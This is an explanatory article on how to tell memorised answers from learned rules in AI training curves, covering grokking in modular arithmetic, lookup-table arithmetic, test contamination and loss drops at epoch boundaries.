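# Telling learned skills from memorised answers in AI training curves

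## Training curves and the difference between remembering and computing an answer

A training curve plots how well a model performs a task against the amount of training it has had. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. On some tasks the score stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply. Researchers have often interpreted this climb as the point when the model stopped relying on memorised answers and learned a general method. Other causes, such as leaked test questions or the rule for marking answers, can produce the same shape.

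A single correct answer doesn't show whether a model remembered it or computed it. Suppose two models both give 632 for 347 + 285. One looks up the answer in a table of sums from its training data. The other works column by column: 7 + 5 is 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1; 4 + 8 + 1 is 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1; 3 + 2 + 1 is 6. Repeating the question won't distinguish the models, but asking for a different sum might, as long as that sum isn't in the table too.

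In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), researchers asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, for 12345678 + 87654321 and got the correct answer, 99999999. When they dropped the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 gave 99999999 again instead of 21111110. They guessed that the model could not calculate at all and that the first sum, with its orderly digits, was common on the internet. Their guess is convincing for that sum but too strong for GPT-3's arithmetic in general, as a count of the training data shows further on.

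### Reading a training curve

During training, an algorithm runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Each adjustment is called an update. For a language model, the loss on a single word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A *p* of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a *p* of 0.01 gives about 4.6. One full pass through the training data is an epoch. Some small networks go through the same examples a thousand times, while the networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) received a new batch at every update to keep memorisation low. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and anyone who has them can test the model as it was at those points.

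Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Training accuracy is measured on the examples the model trained on, and held-out accuracy is measured on examples the developers kept out of training. A plateau is a stretch of training when the measured score barely changes. A jump is a fast rise in accuracy, or a fast fall in loss, after a plateau.

Most curves for large models are less dramatic. The loss drops quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and held-out results stay close to training results, which *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes as what is normally expected in large-scale training. For GPT-3, the gap between the two grew only slightly during training. But these curves average over all kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, points out that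 performance on individual tasks can change sharply while the overall loss declines smoothly.

The best-known jump is grokking, in which held-out accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become near perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual account: the model memorises the training set, sits on a plateau, and "only much later discovers a rule that generalizes". The book notes that the reported delay can change if "near perfect" means 99% instead of 95%.

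The horizontal axis also matters, because it does not always show training time. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) shows a jump from failure to perfect three-digit addition between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples, but each point is a separate model with a training set of a different size. The plot shows how much data the task requires, but not whether any one of those models learned suddenly.

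### Four kinds of correct answer

Verbatim recall is the narrowest kind of remembering. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying what models retain, includes a simple test for it, which gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. A model with only this ability might complete "347 + 285 =" because that string was in its training data, but fail when somebody writes the same question in words.

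A model can also know a fact independently of its wording. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, contrast knowing that Paris is France's capital with remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". To measure knowledge of facts, they trained models on biographies of invented people, then tested them on sentence patterns they had not seen used for that person. *FictionalQA* found that models very often learn facts without being able to reproduce any document that contained them.

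Zucchet and colleagues call only the exact-sentence case memorisation. A wider definition suits the question of jumps better. It includes every correct answer that the model gives because that example, or its answer, was in the training data. By this definition, an invented person's birthplace is memorised however flexibly the model can talk about it, since nobody could work out the birthplace from anything else.

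A partial shortcut is different because it is a real procedure that correctly answers some new questions. For example, a model that adds each column but ignores carries gets 347 + 231 right but answers 522 to 347 + 285. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 55 add up to 9 or less and produce no carry. The same is true of the tens column, so the model scores 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, on random three-digit sums without having memorised any of them.

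Shortcuts that fail less often are much harder to catch. The first network in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* failed when one carry set off another, as in 55555 + 44446. With ten-digit numbers, the longest such chains make up about 3 in 10,000 random questions, so a random test of 1,000 questions has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing none. The researchers noticed the failure and enriched 60% of the training data with rare cases.

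Rule learning means acquiring a procedure that gives correct answers on inputs never seen in training. It comes in degrees, from a crude shortcut to a full algorithm that works on every input of the kind it is meant for. The algorithm need not be the one taught in schools. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found one path through the network that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit, rather than a memorised table or the carrying method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a different arrangement, in which separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds of 347 + 231, a sum that is easy for such a design because it has no carries.

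When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. Claude learned that description from its training data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, points out that a model can know an algorithm as a description of steps or carry it out. A model that describes a method correctly has therefore shown only that it knows about the method.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that a system may combine pockets of memorisation with a real grasp of regularities. GPT-3's arithmetic looks like an example. It therefore makes more sense to ask how a model answers a particular set of questions than whether the model is a memoriser.

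### What a lookup table can score

Counting gives some purchase on that question. Suppose that a model is a pure lookup table. It covers a fraction *f* of the possible inputs, and on the others it guesses, with a success rate of *c*. Its expected accuracy on random inputs is

*f* + (1 − *f*)*c*.

There are 900 three-digit numbers, which make 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs to add. A table with 1% of them (*f* = 0.01) holds 8,100 sums. For the rest, the best fixed guess is 1099, the most common total, which is right for 900 of the 810,000 pairs, so *c* is about 0.11%. The table scores 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0011, or about 1.1%. If 285 + 347 and 347 + 285 count as the same question, the score rises to about 2.1%, but this already uses a small rule. On held-out sums, *f* is zero by construction, so the table can be right only by lucky guesses.

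The network in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* trained on 10,000 sums. Of these, 9,000 had three-digit numbers, about 1% of the possible three-digit pairs. On sums outside its training set, it scored 99.97% when it wrote the answer backwards, units first, and 87% when it wrote the answer in the normal order. It could not have reached either score by looking up memorised answers. The 87% is harder to interpret, because a network that gets one sum in eight wrong may well be using a shortcut.

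With a large language model, *f* is harder to measure because the training data include a good part of the internet. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". The search found 17 of them, or 0.8%. It would have missed sums laid out in other forms, such as a column in a ledger, so the true share could be higher, but it would have to be far higher for memorisation alone to explain GPT-3's results. The model also got about a quarter of four-digit problems right, and a table that did so for addition alone would need more than 20 million entries. Its mistakes also suggest that it was calculating, since it often failed to carry a 1.

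For *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched about 2.6 million records from the later training stages of Olmo-3, a model whose developers publish its data. The search found 76 of the 98 two-digit sums used in the test. A model that had memorised those 76 answers could score at least 78% without doing any arithmetic. The search found only one of 98 four-digit sums, 9999 + 1, and none of 98 six-digit sums. These counts are minimums, because Dalton did not search the much larger body of text from the first stage of training. Two-digit addition is therefore a poor test of whether a model of this kind has learned the rule, and six-digit addition is a far better one.

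### From a jump to a rule

A table and a procedure also differ in how they grow. Each answer to a three-digit sum is one of 1,799 possible totals and takes about 11 bits to store, so 8,100 answers fill some 11 kilobytes and all 810,000 about 1.1 megabytes. Column addition takes the 100 sums of single digits plus a rule for carrying, however many questions there are. Freeborn puts this contrast in terms of description length. Let *L*(*D*) be the length of the data written out item by item, *L*(*H*) the length of a hypothesis about the data, and *L*(*D* | *H*) the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

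*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*).

A lookup table never meets this condition. Column addition does, but a shortcut can too, so Freeborn treats compression as necessary for understanding but not as proof of it.

A jump in accuracy is commonly taken to mean that the model has found one shared procedure, a reading that rests on the same contrast. Storing the answer to 347 + 285 does not help with 512 + 169, so accuracy should rise gradually if the model is memorising answers one by one. A shared procedure applies to every sum, so accuracy can jump as soon as the procedure works. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) lends some support to the claim about memorising. In one experiment, a small model was trained on questions with random answers, which it could only memorise. It took 1,000 epochs to reach 87.8% accuracy on the training set, far longer than real addition or multiplication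 had taken, and held-out accuracy never rose.

The argument matters most for hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or assisting biological weapons work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if such a capability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current evaluation methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment. A developer who could correctly interpret a jump in a training curve would at least know whether the model had learned a new skill or only memorised new answers.

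To infer from a jump in the test score that a model has learned a procedure, we have to assume that the test items are new to the model, that the score tracks the ability, and that the model did not memorise many answers at the same time.

If test items appear in the training data partway through training, *f* rises and the score rises with it, but the model's method doesn't change. Dalton's two-digit sums show how much that alone could raise a score. Tests for hazardous capabilities can leak into training data in the same way.

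The score can mislead even when every question is new. If only complete answers count as correct, a model's score may stay at zero while it gets steadily better at individual digits, and then jump. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* draws the practical lesson from grokking that researchers who see a surprising jump should look for a measure that captures the steady improvement underneath.

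Zucchet and colleagues' results with invented biographies cast doubt on the assumption about memories, which seems the safest of the assumptions. No rule connects the invented people to their birthplaces, so a model has to memorise them, yet accuracy on such facts stayed near zero through a long plateau before it climbed.

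## Modular addition, where the learned algorithm was found in the weights

Invented birthplaces show that a jump can come from memorising, but a jump can also come from learning a rule. The strongest evidence for this is from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts again after 113. Researchers trained small networks on such sums, saw held-out accuracy jump, and worked out from the weights which procedure the networks were using. Earlier checkpoints showed that this procedure had been forming for thousands of epochs before the jump.

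### The first grokking experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named the effect in *Grokking*. Their best-known training curve is for division modulo 97, which is division on a 97-hour clock. Dividing *a* by *b* means finding the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 on this clock. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such questions. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of them and held out the rest. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

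Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 updates. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 updates and did not catch up until nearly a million. With the researchers' usual batches of 512 questions, a million updates is roughly 100,000 passes through the same 4,656 questions.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a different task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the researchers varied the share of possible questions used for training. When that share was around 25 to 30%, reducing it by one percentage point increased the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the training and held-out accuracy curves stayed closer together. On some tasks, held-out accuracy never jumped. For the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorised the training questions but failed to generalise, even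 when it trained on 95% of the possible questions.

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay in a circle. This was a clue to how the successful networks got their answers, which Power and colleagues did not work out.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every update used the whole training set, so one epoch was one update. Held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. A lookup table of the training pairs would have covered only about 30% of the held-out sums, even if it treated a + b and b + a as the same sum.

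The network adds by rotation. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a sum that goes past 112 comes round to the right place by itself. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The value of *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to the start. The calculation has four steps:

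1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Combine them with the standard trigonometric identities:
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. Give every possible answer *c* a score:
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)
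4. Do the same for several values of *k*, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The method works because a cosine is never more than 1, and here it equals 1 only when *c* is the correct answer.

A clock with seven hours is small enough to do by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 on this clock. With *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The second step gives

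cosine: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222

sine: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The third step compares that position with each candidate. Here are the scores for *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, and their total:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
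| Score with *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency raises the right answer's margin over its neighbours from 0.38 to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer.

On a 113-hour clock the numbers are much closer together, so a single wave separates them poorly. Nanda and colleagues point out that the wave with *k* = 14 gives 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, almost as much as it gives the right answer. The wave with *k* = 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so the two together rule it out. Their main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks that started from different random weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each,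 and the frequencies differed between networks.

To test whether the network used the waves in its weights to get its answers, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except those five reduced it by 70%. When they blocked the ten signals that the final layer reads, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27. That is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.73.

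A single frequency accounted for most of the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main network, but the explanation fitted the other 79 less well. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later studied a simpler network with two layers in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They found that each neuron gives a noisy signal at one frequency, and that neurons sharing a frequency are offset evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel when the network adds their signals. They also proved, for a simplified version of training, why each neuron settles on one frequency. Every neuron starts with a little of every frequency, and the one with the largest and best-aligned starting weights grows exponentially faster than the rest. This explains why different random starts lead to different frequencies.

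### When the network learned to add

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they defined two measures of how much earlier checkpoints depended on those frequencies.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the output scores except the key frequencies and a constant. If it is low, those frequencies are enough to produce the right answers.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the five key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread across all the frequencies, so deleting five does little harm. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to rely on the key frequencies even for sums it had already memorised.

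Together with the ordinary losses, the two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

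During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from answering the training questions by memorisation to answering them with the waves, but the ordinary curves show almost no sign of this. On a training example, both mechanisms favour the same answer. On a new sum, the memorising weights still add scores unrelated to the correct answer. These outweigh the scores from the waves, so held-out answers stay wrong. Held-out accuracy jumps when training removes this interference.

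The jump in held-out accuracy at around epoch 10,000 therefore gives too late a date for the learning, because the circuit for addition had been growing since about epoch 1,400. The network still got new sums wrong until the jump, but when Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies at earlier checkpoints, accuracy improved. Part of the ability was therefore already present and could be isolated, which would be the greater concern if the ability were hazardous.

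The change was gradual, so no other single epoch would be a better date for it. Nanda and colleagues describe the circuit as complete before cleanup, but restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was probably still improving when the jump came.

Restricted loss also depends on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, and that they have shown this most completely for grokking. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest result. Using it would not require knowing the final frequencies, but it would require knowing that the network adds with waves. The researchers also could not predict when the jump would come. Memorisation was over by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but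 the later phases came at different times.

### Why the general solution wins

It is odd that the network changes at all once it answers every training question correctly. Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights. In its usual form, training minimises

*L* + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where *L* is the ordinary loss, ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, called the weight norm, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even with perfect accuracy, a network can reduce *L* by giving the right answers higher scores, which makes it more confident. Higher scores usually need larger weights, however, and larger weights increase the penalty.

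Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay favours the most efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the highest scores for a given weight norm. The memorising circuit, like a lookup table, needs a larger weight norm to produce the same scores as the number of examples grows, while the adding circuit, like column addition, does not. So there should be a critical dataset size above which the adding circuit is more efficient. If it is also slower to learn, the network will memorise first and switch later.

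The researchers confirmed the two claims about weight norm. The norm needed for a given score rose with the size of the dataset in networks trained on random answers, but not in networks that relied almost entirely on the wave method. A small simulation supported the claim about speed. The delay disappeared when the general solution was as quick to learn as the memorising one, and held-out loss never fell when the general solution was less efficient.

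Their theory also raised the possibility that a network trained near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, might end up with a mixture of both. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six finished that way, one of them with a held-out accuracy of 83%. Here the intermediate score came from a correct algorithm and memorised answers interfering with each other, so such a score does not have to mean that a network has learned a crude shortcut, as it might for the ordinary addition discussed earlier. The theory also correctly predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise if training continued on a much smaller dataset.

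Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, though. The famous curve from Power and colleagues came from a run without it, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that training by small steps inherently favours efficient circuits and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking in their transformer without weight decay or a substitute such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In a typical run with no weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that no general circuit was forming. But their runs lasted 40,000 updates, while the run by Power and colleagues needed nearly a million, so the process may only have been very slow.

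Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a rival account. A new network starts with random features, meaning the patterns in the input that its neurons happen to respond to. In what theorists call lazy training, the weights move so little that these features hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear model:

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

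*w*₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇*f* for how the output responds to a small change in each weight. A lazy network fits the training data by recombining the features it began with. If they don't suit the task, it can do well on the training examples and badly on other examples. In rich training, the features change. On this account, grokking happens when a network first fits its training data lazily and only later learns useful features.

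Kumar and colleagues support this with a counterexample to the weight-decay account. They trained a two-layer network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked even though its weight norm went up. They also controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets the network fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, which keeps training lazy. When they multiplied the output of Nanda and colleagues' transformer by a small constant, the delay almost vanished.

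Their account also makes sense of an earlier finding. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They produced the delay on handwritten digits by starting with unusually large weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that large starting weights matter because they make training lazy, and they removed that delay by changing the output constant without changing the starting weights.

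The two accounts can be combined. Varma and colleagues explain why the network eventually relies on the general circuit, but list why that circuit develops slowly as an open question. Kumar and colleagues offer a possible reason, and allow that weight decay may push a network out of lazy training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes training as a fast lazy fit followed by a slow drift towards smaller weights.

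Work from 2026 has put numbers on the drift. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially from its value after memorisation, *V*mem, to the value that the general solution needs, *V*gen. The delay is then proportional to

(1/γ) ln(*V*mem/*V*gen)

where γ is the rate of shrinkage. Halving the rate doubles the wait. The law also implies that there should be no delay when the general solution has the larger norm. This was the case for sparse parity, a task that asks whether the number of 1s in a few particular positions is odd, and there was no delay in any of 15 runs.

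*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks learning modular arithmetic generalised at weight norms within 1 to 2% of each other, even when the share of data used for training doubled. But networks also grokked above and below that value, so the norm seems to affect how long generalisation takes rather than whether it can happen. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows that, in the model it analyses, the delay before generalisation can persist without weight decay. Weight decay is best seen as one of several things that control the delay, though it can have a large effect when training includes it.

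### A race between memorising and generalising

If the delay exists because memorising is faster, it should disappear in networks that memorise slowly. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this by training small transformers of different sizes on modular division. They used ten primes between 97 and 139 as clock sizes, trained each model on half of the possible questions, and ran each combination of prime and model size ten times.

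Networks with more than enough capacity to memorise their training set could generalise without delay, so grokking does not begin as soon as a network has that capacity. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, or weight. For a 113-hour clock, the training set has 6,328 questions, and each answer takes about 6.85 bits to store under their way of counting. Memorising the whole set therefore takes some 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters.

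Whether a network memorised or generalised first mattered more. To measure memorising speed, Song and Ye counted the epochs a network needed to learn an equivalent amount of random data. On their fitted curve, this rose from about 37 epochs when the data would fill 10% of the network's capacity to about 1,000 at 40%. To measure generalising speed, they counted the epochs until held-out accuracy on division reached 99%. The smallest networks learned neither the training set nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised before they could memorise, and showed no delay. Networks larger than these memorised first and then grokked.

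The network size at which the two times crossed was a good guide to where grokking began. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical order. The predicted sizes themselves were less accurate, since grokking typically started in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The gap varied with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating whenever they change.

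Song and Ye then extrapolated to larger primes. Their fitted curves stop crossing at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), above which no size of model should grok consistently. The trend was right but the cutoff was only approximate, since they found five cases of consistent grokking above it, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

They define grokking loosely, as any delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and 98% held-out accuracy, as long as all ten runs have one. In the 24 combinations of prime and model size they reran as a check, the shortest delay for each was at most 16 epochs. Typical delays may have been longer, but these are far from the thousandfold gap that made grokking famous.

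A delayed jump therefore shows which process finished first, and the lack of a delay is not evidence of memorisation. Nanda and colleagues also found that networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, using the same wave method as the networks that grokked.

### How far the result carries

Grokking depends on training a network repeatedly on the same limited data. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer on ordinary five-digit addition, with new random sums at every update. Training loss and held-out loss fell together, with a separate sharp drop as the network learned each digit of the answer. When the researchers limited the training set to 700 sums, a gap appeared between the two curves. In an earlier blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) concluded that a jump in learning is the more basic effect, and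 that restricting the data and adding weight decay turns it into grokking. Language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, so researchers need to examine those models' own checkpoints to find out whether they show similar delays.

Even with repeated data, grokking happens only under narrow conditions. The single-layer transformer grokked when it trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs, but it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs on 10 or 20%. On a 53-hour clock, it generalised only when the researchers made weight decay five times stronger. On a 401-hour clock with 30% of the pairs, it generalised straight away at every weight decay strength they tried.

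Modular addition is also unusual in having two very different solutions. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no circuits between those that are efficient but learned slowly and those that are inefficient but learned quickly. A language model needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and they expect the circuits for these to vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. If so, there is no particular reason to expect one sharp switch from memorising to understanding.

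In a later comment on the blog post, Nanda called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" that appears only when the training settings are just right, and thought it could mislead people about how language models learn. Nanda thought something like true reasoning is plausibly a mix of many circuits, each learned in its own jump, and is unlikely to arrive all at once. Nanda also considered the techniques too specific to modular addition to be much use on real models, except possibly for studying how language models add, and wrote that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret.

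## How memorised answers produce jumps

The accuracy of the modular addition networks jumped because a general rule had replaced stored answers. Memorising can also produce jumps, in two ways. When a model trains on the same examples several times, its training loss can fall abruptly at the start of each new pass through the data. When a model has to memorise many unrelated facts, such as the invented birthplaces, its accuracy climbs only after it has developed a way to look facts up.

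### Drops at the start of each epoch

Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, described a training curve that they first took for a software bug. They were fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further on a narrower task) to answer science questions with five options each, over three epochs. Training loss dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch, and from 0.5 to below 0.2 at the end of the second. It hardly changed within the second and third epochs. These losses correspond to the model giving the right option a probability of about 45%, then 61%, then more than 82%. Other developers told them they had seen the same stepped curve, some with training code they had written themselves.

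The shape makes sense if the model remembers something about each question after seeing it once. During the first epoch every question is new, so the training loss is in effect a held-out loss. When a question comes up in the second epoch, the model has seen it exactly once before. If one exposure is enough to lower the loss, the loss drops as soon as the second epoch starts, then stays level because every question in that epoch has had the same single exposure. Most neural networks need many epochs to memorise any particular example, so their loss curves don't show where one epoch ends and the next begins.

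A companion report, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, describes a control experiment. Whitaker fine-tuned a model in two separate runs, one on 5,000 examples for three epochs and the other on 15,000 examples for one epoch. Both runs had 1,875 updates and the same learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The sudden drops appeared only in the run that repeated its data.

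Howard and Whitaker also did a two-epoch run in which they raised the learning rate over the first 10% of each epoch and then gradually lowered it. They kept the questions in the same order in both epochs. If the model was memorising questions on first exposure, it should have memorised best the ones it saw at a high learning rate, and the curve fits this. Training loss didn't drop at the start of the second epoch, because the model had first seen those questions while the learning rate was still very low. Loss then fell sharply towards the end of the first 10%. Late in the epoch it rose, as the model reached questions it had first seen after the learning rate had come back down. Neither researcher could remember seeing training loss rise like that at a reasonable learning rate.

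The learning rate followed the same course in both epochs, so the plunge could partly reflect what the model was learning at that moment rather than what it had kept from the first epoch. Held-out loss got worse during the plunge, so the model was not simply improving at the task. Still, it would have been cleaner to take one checkpoint from the end of the first epoch and measure its loss on all the training questions in order.

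Some drops at epoch boundaries have more to do with the training algorithm than with memorised answers. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (Liu and Ma, 2024) studies curves in which the loss falls sharply at the start of each epoch and then gradually rises. Liu and Ma traced the pattern to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and to the common practice of reshuffling the data between epochs. After a reshuffle, some examples from the end of one epoch reappear almost immediately, which makes the first updates of the new epoch unusually large. The sawtooth nearly vanished when they stopped reshuffling. They also reproduced it by minimising 10,000 simple quadratic functions, without a neural network, and concluded that the pattern is not necessarily a sign of overfitting.

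This can't explain Howard and Whitaker's learning-rate experiment, which did not reshuffle the data, but it could well add to the drops in runs that do reshuffle. Liu and Ma's sawtooth disappeared when they drew each batch at random from the whole dataset. That result fits either explanation, because without epochs the examples don't all become familiar at once.

The staircase still appears in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko, 2026), which reports on a small language model trained to describe what a protein does from its amino acid sequence. Training ran for three epochs, or 6,336 updates, and the loss dropped at updates 2,112 and 4,224, exactly when the second and third epochs began. Training loss was 0.290, against 0.470 on held-out proteins. The model therefore typically gave the correct next token (a word or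 part of a word) a probability of about 75% on familiar proteins and 63% on new ones.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, warns that verbatim recall usually takes substantial repetition, and that apparent cases of a language model reciting a text after reading it once are often reconstructions of text that follows a template. Howard and Whitaker's model had a much easier task. It only had to raise the probability of one of five options, and even a small increase lowers the loss, whereas reciting a passage requires dozens of correct tokens in a row. These results therefore don't show that a language model can recite a text after one reading.

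### When loss and accuracy disagree

In another of Howard and Whitaker's runs, held-out loss got worse in the third epoch while held-out accuracy kept improving. Both can happen at once because loss depends on the model's confidence as well as on which answer it ranks highest.

Suppose a model gets 6 out of 10 new questions right, giving the correct option a probability of 0.6 on those and 0.1 on the others. Its average loss is

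0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 2.30 = 1.23.

After more training it gets 7 right. It now gives the correct option 0.99 on those seven, but only 0.001 on the three it gets wrong:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 6.91 = 2.08.

Accuracy has gone up by ten percentage points and the loss has risen by more than two-thirds. Howard and Whitaker think this happened to their model. In their view, it became very confident because it had memorised the training questions, and it carried that confidence over to questions it had not memorised.

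*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a model trained for 20 epochs still got more than 70% of the test questions right after its perplexity on the test answers had climbed to 16. A perplexity of 16 means that the model typically gave each token of the reference answer a probability of only one in 16. A correct solution can be written in many ways, and the model had concentrated its probability on its own wording, which left little for the wording of the reference answer.

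Heavy memorisation can accompany large gains on new questions. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on worked solutions to reasoning problems for a fixed 51,200 updates. One pass through 51,200 examples gave an average score of 17.2% on three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions. Thirty-two passes through 1,600 examples gave 38.8%, even though the model by then predicted essentially every token of its training solutions correctly and its held-out loss had risen.

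Some of that gain came from the models learning to finish their answers, since an unfinished attempt scores nothing. They finished only 24% of attempts after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may mostly bring out abilities the model already had, though they leave the cause open. More repetition does not always help. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, did best with 8 epochs, scoring 29.1%, and scored only 12.4% with 128.

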